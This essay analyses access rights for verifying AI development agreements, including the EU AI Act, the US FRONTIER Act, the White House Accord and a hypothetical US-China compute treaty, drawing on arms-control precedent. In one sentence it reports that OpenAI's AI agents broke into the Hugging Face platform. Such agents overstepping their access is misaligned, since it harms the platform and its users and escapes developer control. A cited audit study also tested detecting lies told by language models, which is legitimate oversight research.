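# Verification and audit access rights in agreements on AI development

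## What an access right is and which agreements contain one

A verification or audit access right is a provision in an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) development that entitles one party to see, enter, measure or question something another party controls. A government may hold such a right against another government, a regulator against a company, or an outside evaluator against the developer whose model it tests. Arms-control treaties have contained similar rights for decades, but in AI they are recent and rare, and the existing ones bind companies rather than states.

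An access right is consent to inspection, given in advance and in a form that the giver cannot easily take back. Suppose two governments promise not to train any AI model above a certain size but grant each other no access rights. Each can photograph the other's data centres from orbit, but a data centre used to train a forbidden model looks much the same as one used to answer customers' queries. Telling them apart takes a closer inspection, and whoever runs the data centre has to consent to it.

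### What there is to inspect

A developer makes an AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process a very large body of text, code and images and adjust billions of numbers until the model's output is good enough. Those numbers are the model's weights. Anyone who copies them has the model, so developers guard them closely. Compute means the chips and the processing they do, both in training and when people later use the model.

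Engineers count processing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A bill now before the US House of Representatives sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 8,000 years to perform that many, so a developer would need about 32,000 such chips to finish in three months.

An evaluation log records the inputs, outputs, settings, tools and scores of a test on a model, and the version of the model tested. The version matters because a developer could test one version and release another.

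Much of the writing on verification starts with compute rather than the model itself. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says this is partly because nobody can yet read a model's inner workings reliably enough to prove anything about them to a rival. Chips are physical, countable and hard to hide in large numbers, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

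### Evaluation, monitoring, audit and verification

An evaluation is a test of a model, for example of whether it can break into a computer network unaided. Monitoring is the continuous or repeated collection of data, such as meter readings of the power a data centre draws. In an audit, an outside body examines a developer's systems, records or practices against stated claims or rules. Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement, and judging that evidence. Collecting power readings, for example, becomes verification only when someone compares them with what the other party promised.

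Writers use these terms inconsistently. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) counts testing, monitoring and checks on legal compliance as part of third-party auditing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board treats audits by people as one of four means of verification. The other three are software that leaves records that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to what it has run, and legal protection for employees who report on their employers.

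States still need access rights when they use technical means of verification. A state can rely on a tamper-proof log only if it has the right to receive the log and to check that the device producing it is genuine.

### The parts of an access right

An access right has a holder, a duty-bearer, an object, conditions and a remedy. A provision that lacks any of these may still be useful, but it is weaker than a right.

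An access right has a holder, who may demand access, and a duty-bearer, who must then allow it. That duty distinguishes an access right from mere freedom to look. In 1913 the jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished a claim, which exists only where someone else owes a matching duty, from a liberty, which others are free to obstruct. A state that watches a rival's data centres by satellite is exercising a liberty, so the rival may put a roof over the cooling plant unless an agreement forbids concealment.

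The object of an access right is what the holder may examine. Loose drafting does the most damage here, because "access to the model" can mean anything from typing questions into it to reading its internal activity layer by layer. Goyal and colleagues measured how much this difference matters by simulating audits in which they varied how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a neural network the auditor could train to interpret the results. Extra queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a model treats two groups of people differently, a task for which the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers. Deeper access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had passed off the response to one input as the response to another. In a third task, spotting lies told by four large language models,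 access to the first hidden layer was crucial and the other resources helped modestly.

A developer that refuses to open a model's internals can therefore sometimes, but not always, make up for it by allowing more queries. The audits were simulated and the models were small or openly available, so I would not expect the exact trade-offs to hold for a frontier system. Even so, an access clause should list queries and computing time as well as the model.

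The conditions on an access right specify when the holder may use it, how often, with how much notice and with what protection for unrelated secrets. These conditions can determine whether the parties reach an agreement. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy magazine, in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington was asking for seven. The talks produced no comprehensive ban, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests, for which inspectors were most needed.

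The remedy is what follows if the duty-bearer refuses access, such as a fine, a suspended licence, a formal finding of breach, or the other side's release from its own promises. If there is no remedy, a duty-bearer that refuses faces only embarrassment.

### Treaty, contract and statute

Access rights have three legal sources, including treaties and private contracts. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a member state may request a challenge inspection of any facility on another member's territory, and that member must let the inspectors in. Outside evaluators usually get their access rights from contracts or similar private terms. For example, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, with seven agreed questions, after the company's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

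Statutes can impose access on a company that never agreed to it. Article 92 of the EU AI Act is the clearest case in force and has all five parts. The holder is the European Commission, acting through its AI Office or independent experts it appoints. The duty-bearer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The object is the model, which the Commission may ask to access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The conditions are that the Commission must be either checking compliance after the documents it requested proved insufficient or investigating EU-wide risks, and that its request must give the legal basis, purpose and deadline. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

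The United States has no federal equivalent. The closest proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would require developers of frontier models to publish information, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for this approach, says the government would license these verifiers, who would compete for business, and could revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved poor.

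*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other substantial modification. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in its original training run and 2 × 10^25 in later reinforcement learning would therefore qualify, although neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

None of this is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released a summary of a rewritten version on 19 November, but that the full text was still unpublished ten days later. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

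The July version would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in areas that include third-party audits, while the November summary would let more protective state laws stand. The difference matters to Illinois, among other states. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Illinois legislators passed Senate Bill 315 in May 2026 to increase transparency and accountability in the largest models. By September, Trahan's office was listing Illinois with California and New York among the states with frontier safety laws. Transparency in a statute of this kind amounts to an access right only if someone outside the company may examine what lies behind the published document, because a bare duty to publish lets the developer choose what others see.

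### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred term for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. The accord describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, empower an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, engage an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports.

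The Accord does not give the external auditor an access right. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no auditor and sets up no common one. It also does not fix a testing method. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate as intended, but the text does not mention weights, logs or computing records. It sets no conditions of access and provides no remedy if a company engages an auditor and then shows it very little. An auditor that wants more access has to negotiate for it in a contract.

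US practice on foreign investment sets a stricter standard. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews deals for national security risks and can negotiate binding conditions with the companies involved. By law, those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a writer whose team at CFIUS negotiated such agreements argues that the Accord leaves all of that work to others. The signers "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken them. If a clause instead said that a company *shall* give a named auditor its training logs within ten days of a request, a missed deadline would show that the company had broken it.

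This criticism is right about the audit clause but slightly too harsh on the rest. In the closing lines, the signers also state that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, which is firmer than "should". But that sentence doesn't entitle anyone outside the companies to anything. The comparison with CFIUS is also limited, because a company accepts CFIUS's terms to get a deal approved, and the six signatories needed no such approval to keep training models.

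Developers can still come under pressure to grant voluntary access. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that in the same month the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use, then lifted them at the end of the month. A developer that saw this might well hesitate to decline a review. The government would then get its review, but it could not cite an agreed scope if the developer showed it less than it wanted.

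### Between states: no inspection yet, and a running example

As of early December 2026, no publicly known agreement between states gives one of them the right to inspect AI development in another. According to the official wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September commit them to exchanging views and communicating about incidents. After the two presidents met again in November, the US Treasury Secretary spoke of an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement that included it. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires its parties to report on what they have done but does not provide for inspections. Article 92 of the EU AI Act comes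 closest because a body above the member states holds the power, but that power applies to companies, not governments.

An agreement with inspection rights therefore has to be hypothetical, and the article in War on the Rocks describes one precisely enough to test. In it, the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers. Both may keep building more capable models, but neither may allow a run above the threshold unless it is declared and monitored. The agreement gives each country warning, so that neither has to mobilise in a panic over what the other might be doing.

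The bargain depends on both governments expecting any lead in the race to be small and temporary, because then each gains from knowing what the other is training. If one expects a lead to be lasting and decisive, warning helps only the government that is behind, and the one ahead has little reason to sign. The case also leaves out third countries, whose chips and cloud services a real agreement would have to cover.

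| Part of the right | In the US-China example | Still to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | A technical secretariat that the two states govern jointly | Who appoints its staff, and what happens when the two states disagree |
| Duty-bearer | AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters, bound by national law | Runs that a company places in a third country |
| Object | Authenticated records of chip use, for comparison with chip inventories | The threshold, and which chips count |
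| Conditions | Managed access when evidence suggests a breach | How much evidence is enough, and whether a state may refuse |
| Remedy | Consequences agreed in advance for a significant breach | What counts as significant, and who decides |

In the example, the secretariat may "request" managed access. This gives it an access right only if the state that receives the request must grant it. If the state may decline, the secretariat is in much the same position as an auditor under the White House Accord.

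## What arms-control experience can and cannot show about AI

The case for verifying AI agreements leans heavily on arms control. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe how thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, watching every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. If enemies could agree to that, the thought goes, they could agree to inspect data centres. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

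1. Rival states have agreed to limit weapons and have checked that the limits held.
2. The checks were acceptable because they showed whether a party was complying without revealing too much else.
3. AI development resembles the weapons for which such checks were possible.
4. So the inspectorates, sensors and declarations of those treaties would do a similar job for AI.

### How often rivals have checked each other

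Rivals have limited arms and verified the limits, but less often than the US inspections at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk suggest, and often without admitting inspectors. The Washington and London naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had no inspections, so governments relied on spies and newspapers. This was possible because battleships take years to build, usually in the open. The first US-Soviet limits on long-range missiles, SALT I in 1972, relied on satellites for verification. Some attempts at restraint have failed outright. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, contrasts the successful ban on blinding lasers with the failed attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities.

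Arms control's successes also come from periods when both governments wanted a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* puts that willingness ahead of any technical question about proving compliance. A good inspection method can remove one objection to an agreement, but it cannot make governments want the agreement.

### The transparency trade-off

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because the inspections needed to catch cheating can also expose the inspected side to attack. A team that enters a military base to look for banned weapons, for example, also learns how to attack the base. This would explain why rivals keep arming even when both could save money by negotiating the outcome that an arms race would produce anyway. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain their failure to negotiate,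 since inspectors with enough access would catch the cheat.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. The potential cheat keeps its promise if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects a round that has not succeeded. Arming costs k. G is the cheat's gain from having new weapons rather than facing the punishment it otherwise would. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict, which the monitor can use to reward compliance, and δ discounts the future slightly. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

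As an invented example, suppose the disputed goods are worth 100 in total, and a conflict would leave the monitor with 60 and its rival with 30, destroying the other 10. An attempt by the rival to arm costs 1 and succeeds one time in ten, and success would raise its share from 30 to 80. With δ at 0.99, a deal without inspections holds only if the monitor can detect from outside at least a third of failed attempts.

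If the monitor can't detect cheating without inspections, the rival has to let inspectors in, and the deal must also remain better for both sides than breaking it. With 100 to divide, the rival could get about 34 by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, which leaves at most about 66 for the monitor. If the inspectors' discoveries make attacking worth more than 66 to the monitor, no division satisfies both sides. Inspectors therefore need enough access to catch cheating, but not so much that their findings make an attack attractive, and sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

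In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspection reveals nothing militarily useful, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. A large prize for winning the race calls for closer monitoring but doesn't by itself rule out a deal, contrary to the common objection that the prize in AI is too large for any promise to hold. But in the model, the monitoring state can offer its rival concessions on whatever they are disputing in return for holding back. The US-China example offers only mutual warning, so the model's conclusion may not apply to it.

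Iraq is their clearest case of the trade-off. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. The office that had concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. The holder of an access right can therefore misread a refusal, since a state may refuse entry because it is cheating or because it has something else to protect.

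The treaty behind the Votkinsk inspections shows how negotiators can make inspections easier to accept. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile facilities at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept the same terms at home. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, American negotiators proposed access to a single production site and devised a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders decided that inspection would embarrass their military more than weaken it. Both sides reached a treaty by accepting less certainty of catching violations.

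Coe and Vaynman chose their own cases, and most other explanations of why arms talks fail could apply alongside theirs. They note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of those races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### Missiles, biotechnology and AI clusters

Whether AI resembles the successful cases depends on which features matter. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) propose distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, judging by its physical form, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on its cost. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability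 is low, and they learn more about unrelated things when integration is high.

Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapons technologies by how easily their military uses can be distinguished from civilian ones and how deeply they are integrated into the military and the civilian economy. They then compared the results with the record of negotiations. Agreements almost never emerged for technologies that were both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, a combination they call a dead zone.

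| Technology | Can observers tell military from civilian use? | Integration | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Yes: silos look unlike space-launch pads | Low | Limits, at first checked by satellite |
| Production of nuclear material | No: one plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material | Low | Intrusive international inspections |
| Warships | Yes: heavy guns and armour | High | Limits checked by national intelligence |
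| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | High | A ban with major verification problems |
| AI clusters (extrapolated) | Not reliably from outside | High and rising | Nothing with inspection rights |

Negotiations over anti-satellite weapons illustrate the dead zone. American and Soviet officials held three rounds of talks on banning these weapons between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the Shuttle was civilian but could not find a way to prove it. Inspection might have settled the matter, but the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed could create an unacceptable risk.

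Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall in the same zone, because any sign that a system is military will lie deep in its code. But their prediction concerns military AI systems, and their 24 cases exclude components such as microprocessors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), the War on the Rocks article that supplied the US-China example, places large computing clusters somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. A cluster is a big industrial installation that needs power, cooling and thousands of scarce chips, but it may serve researchers, paying customers and intelligence agencies in the same week.

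How hard an agreement is to verify depends largely on what it forbids. A rule against military AI would require inspectors to judge what a model is for. The US-China example only requires them to establish how much processing a training run used, whether the run produced a medical model or a cyberweapon. This removes the hardest part of detection, though inspectors would still have to tell one large run from many small jobs. It does little to solve the disclosure problem, because the records inspectors would need also show how the laboratory works.

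NIPP, a US defence-policy institute, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon to count and cap. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that the real competition is over inputs such as chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a good reason not to count models as if they were warheads, but it does not show that states can't count chips, which are one of the inputs NIPP lists.

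A technology can also change category. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but signed SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the missiles, which had moved into silos while space rockets stayed on open pads, and they cite a 1971 US intelligence estimate that emphasised those physical differences. (Vaynman co-wrote both studies.) Both changes probably helped, but for AI the first suggests building better sensors and the second suggests building data centres that are easier to inspect. Location affects how easy that is, since an inspector who visits a cluster on a military base also learns about the base. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, includes among its best practices that governments keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

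### What 99 treaty mechanisms show

During a two-day research sprint in April 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied treaties using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They distinguished mechanisms in which the parties inspect each other from those that rely on an institution, whether the treaty creates that institution or uses an existing one.

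In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases and institutions inspected them in 4.9%. In multilateral treaties, the institutional share was 47.4%, probably because a treaty with 100 members has 4,950 pairs of states that might want to inspect each other. A neutral body removes the need for those separate inspections, and its findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for instance, keeps cameras and seals at declared nuclear sites. The researchers conclude from this that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of compute, with visits as a backup.

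The figures show what negotiators have usually chosen, but not whether those choices worked, because they don't record whether any mechanism detected cheating. The database also leaves out talks that failed, such as the 1963 negotiations over a full test ban, so it cannot show which designs make agreement more likely. The remote-monitoring result doesn't show that creating an institution leads to better sensors, since nuclear treaties may need both. The tenfold gap between bilateral and multilateral treaties is also sensitive to classification: 4.9% of at most 99 mechanisms is fewer than five, so reclassifying one or two would change the gap considerably.

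Even so, the US-China example has little precedent, because it gives verification to a secretariat that the two states run jointly, and two-party treaties have almost never relied on an institution. Precedent would suggest that American and Chinese inspectors visit each other's sites, but that is also the arrangement that makes each side worry most about espionage.

The database is more useful on national technical means, the satellites and other remote sensors that a state operates without entering another's territory. It contains ten clauses in which parties promise not to interfere with such monitoring and seven that prohibit concealment, all in bilateral treaties. Such a clause turns a state's freedom to monitor into something closer to an access right. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would like to see one in a multilateral AI treaty, where it would be new.

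It would protect only part of what an AI agreement needs. Harack and colleagues think unilateral monitoring can reveal the broad shape of a rival's investment in chips and power, but can't reliably show what the chips are computing.

### Dual use, pay and speed

Andersson Sundén and colleagues overstate the contrast between AI and earlier arms control when they cite dual use as the first of three ways the comparison fails. They point out that sarin has no civilian purpose, whereas a cluster of AI chips can train medical models or cyberweapons. But the plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and states still accepted intrusive inspection of them. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to nuclear technology being separate from most other activity, so inspectors see little beyond the nuclear work itself. AI is as dual-use as uranium but harder to inspect, because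 it is spreading through offices, laboratories and armed forces.

Staff pay is a simpler problem. Inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But the chemical inspectorate has only about 100 inspectors. Paying that many people $3 million each would cost $300 million a year, which two large governments could afford if they thought the agreement mattered. Much of the work would also be checking chips and records, and an inspectorate could hire people for that from outside frontier research.

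Money does least to solve the problem of speed. The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection procedures date from 1997 and remain largely valid, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, add that private laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules.

Harack and colleagues offer the most developed reply. They deliberately assume the worst case, in which developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence services use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover even that work. They still conclude that states could verify rules on data-centre computation within a few years of serious effort, though not today. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices. One scheme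 for data centres would install purpose-built verification hardware and send sensitive checks to a separate facility that both sides have examined. Nobody has yet built such designs at scale, so this judgement is weaker evidence than a treaty that has operated for years.

A state may be able to verify compliance with a compute threshold perfectly even after the threshold has stopped being a good indicator of capability. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a developer could match a run of 10^26 operations with 1.25 × 10^25, and would not have to declare it under a threshold set at 10^26. Daley makes the same point about models that gain abilities by processing for longer when people use them, with no new training run. Negotiators would need a procedure for revising the threshold, which was much less necessary in missile treaties.

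### Separating proof of compliance from other secrets

If the transparency trade-off is the main obstacle, the best remedy is a check that reveals only whether a party is complying, a property Daley calls filterability. The system itself should separate the compliance result from everything else, rather than rely on a promise that inspectors will ignore what they happen to see. The inspected party should also be able to confirm what the other side collected, kept and passed on. The American missile sensor of the 1980s was partly filterable.

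Suppose that under the US-China example a laboratory reports its total chip use every day. The secretariat can add up the figures and compare them with the threshold. But the figures also show when the laboratory starts large runs, how often its equipment fails and how quickly it can shift chips from one job to another. If the laboratory instead sends only a daily yes or no on whether a run has passed the threshold, it gives away far less. A rival may still be able to estimate when to expect a new model from the date of the first yes.

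Daley argues that better analysis can both help and hinder verification. The software that spots a forbidden training run in a set of records can also combine harmless-looking records with satellite images, job advertisements and power data to work out a laboratory's plans. A state that hands over data today must also consider what its rival could extract from the stored copy in five years. It therefore offers less data, and the rival, now less certain that the state is complying, asks for more.

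Coe and Vaynman, by contrast, expect better sensors to help arms control. The two positions are compatible. Better analysis of what a state can already see from outside reduces its need for access, which makes a deal easier. Better analysis of data a rival has handed over raises both the chance of detection and the harm from disclosure, and the net effect depends on which grows faster. Nobody has measured this for AI, and Daley bases his argument here on reasoning rather than an experiment. He also says it is conjecture whether monitoring frontier compute can achieve filterability against a hostile state. The work he cites on minimal disclosure covers six bounded tasks.

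Handing the data to a neutral body would help only if both sides trusted it to report cheating and keep everything else confidential. Iraq had reason to doubt that UN weapons inspectors could keep other information confidential.

Any verification system would leave some uncertainty, and governments would argue about how much to accept. During the test-ban debates, scientists knew that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do unnoticed. The physics limited the dispute but did not settle it. Governments negotiating an AI agreement would have similar arguments about how large a hidden training run monitors must be able to find, and how soon.

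### Which IAEA tools carry over

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) lists 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes, and looks for equivalents in AI model development and compute. She does not address whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". For each tool, she considers how hard it would be to build, whether it needs several countries to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could be ready. She works through three examples that cover the range of answers.

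An open-source database gets a high rating. The IAEA updates its version twice a day with news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, and analysts check the entries by hand. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting, in which developers publish more than the law requires, gets a medium rating because it depends on their goodwill. A hardware inventory, in which operators list every chip and server in a data centre for a central authority, gets a low rating.

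The ratings fall as the need for an access right grows. The database requires no access, while the inventory requires a body that can demand it, and no such body exists. Krawec's low rating for the inventory reflects the lack of such a body more than any technical obstacle, so it would rise under an agreement like the US-China example, which creates a secretariat to receive such lists. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and she did not test the tools on a real data centre.

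She also recommends the IAEA's practice of comparing sources. The agency checks a state's reports against its own inspectors' measurements and public information, so a false declaration must be consistent with both to go undetected. An AI inspectorate could similarly compare a chip inventory with sales records and power use.

A nuclear inventory lets inspectors find a discrepancy even if they arrive late, because the operator must account for any uranium that the plant held last year and no longer has. An inventory of chips can show that a chip exists, but the chip need not carry any trace of the work it did last month. Unless someone recorded that work at the time, an inspector may have no way to establish what the chip did.

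## Inspection scope: sites, activities and triggers

The scope of an inspection right determines which sites inspectors may visit, which activities they may examine there, which of a party's claims they may test and which period they may ask about. A right can be broad in one of these respects and too narrow in another. For example, inspectors who may enter every declared cluster, but only to count chips, have wide access to sites and almost none to activities.

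The period that inspections cover is easy to overlook. Suppose the threshold in the US-China example is 10^26 operations, and a laboratory performs 7 × 10^25 operations of a training run before the agreement takes effect and 4 × 10^25 afterwards. The whole run passes the threshold, but inspectors who may see only the later records will find little more than a third of it. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar problem by requiring members to declare any chemical weapons production facility they have had since 1 January 1946.

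*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes inspecting data centres, chip factories and AI developers. A data centre holds the chips and any logs of their use. At a chip factory, inspectors can estimate the maximum output from the floor area and the number of lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. At a developer's offices, they can review code and interview the people who wrote it. If an agreement allowed inspections only at data centres, inspectors would have to rely on a state's own count of the chips it had made.

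An inspection site also needs a defined boundary. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the state that requests an inspection draws a perimeter at least ten metres outside any building it wants to include. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, would allow a search area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, because instruments can locate an underground explosion only roughly. A perimeter suits a data centre, but a training run can extend beyond it if engineers link clusters in two cities. Inspectors would then need the right to follow the run to other sites as well as to enter the first building.

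### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration is correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the listed sites and comparing what they find with the declaration. Completeness is harder to test because it concerns places that are not on the list. Before the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites but did not detect its undeclared weapons programme.

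Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the IAEA's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. In the early 1970s the agency adopted a model agreement, INFCIRC/153, for states that had renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, but in practice inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared facilities, and on routine visits they could go only to agreed points inside them. The agreement also allowed special inspections elsewhere if a state's information proved inadequate, but before 1991 the agency had never used that power to visit an undeclared site.

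Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and reported no discrepancy in the declared material. Inspectors gained much wider powers, under a UN Security Council resolution, only after Iraq's defeat in the war. They then found a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium, with some of the work in other buildings at Tuwaitha itself. The earlier inspectors had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct, and could infer very little from this about whether it was complete.

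The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997 (INFCIRC/540), which states accept separately from the older agreement. It requires them to declare much more, including research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of certain equipment, every building on a nuclear site and plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can go to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can also ask to take environmental samples at a location the state never declared. If the state cannot provide access there, it must try to satisfy the agency by other means. The protocol does not allow the agency to check all this information systematically, so inspectors need a reason to go.

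The wider declarations would transfer to AI better than the sampling, because a training run leaves no particles to collect. If a state had to declare both its chip purchases and its site inventories, and it reported buying 600,000 chips but holding 560,000, it would have to explain the other 40,000. At the chip speed used in the earlier 10^26 calculation, 40,000 chips could complete an above-threshold run in about ten weeks.

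An incomplete declaration does not always mean cheating. Trapp (2019) records in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that at the end of 1999, more than two years after the convention took effect, almost a third of initial declarations were still outstanding, often because governments lacked expertise or the necessary laws. The United States was also late in declaring its chemical industry. A new AI secretariat should expect similar delays, especially from states that have never counted their chips. It would have to help states with late declarations while watching for declarations that were deliberately incomplete.

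### Routine selection, challenge and automatic triggers

Routine inspections need no suspicion, so a visit does not imply an accusation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Provisions for Verification Measures Pursuant to Articles IV, V and VI*, inspectors visit each declared facility that is subject to inspection soon after the state declares it, to check the information provided. Later inspections depend on what is being inspected. Trapp contrasts nuclear inspectors, who account for material item by item, with chemical inspectors, who mostly rely on risk assessment and spot checks. An AI inspectorate would probably need both methods, because it could account for chips one by one but could examine only a sample of the work they do.

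Routine inspections cover sites selected from a declared list, while challenge inspections are meant to reach undeclared sites. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member request a challenge inspection in another member's territory or any other place under its jurisdiction or control. The requesting state must supply the information behind its suspicion and refrain from unfounded requests. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if an unusually large majority votes to do so within 12 hours. In the US, rules from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security allow a challenge inspection to go ahead even if a private site's owner does not consent.

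No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations and Cuba had accused the United States, yet neither accuser had asked for an inspection. The Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging members to set a precedent.

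Tucker names three considerations for a government deciding whether to request an inspection: politics, the protection of its intelligence sources, and the risk of a retaliatory inspection. The concern about sources would be acute in AI. If a government learned of a forbidden run from an engineer inside the laboratory, the details in its request might identify the engineer.

Syria provides the strongest evidence that a lack of legal power was not what prevented challenge inspections. It joined the convention in 2013 under threat of military strikes, and inspectors then oversaw the elimination of the chemical stockpile it declared. By 2014 there were new reports of chemical attacks and doubts about whether the declaration had been complete, but members still did not request a challenge inspection. Trapp thinks they feared the political risk and the damage a failed first attempt would do to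 the mechanism.

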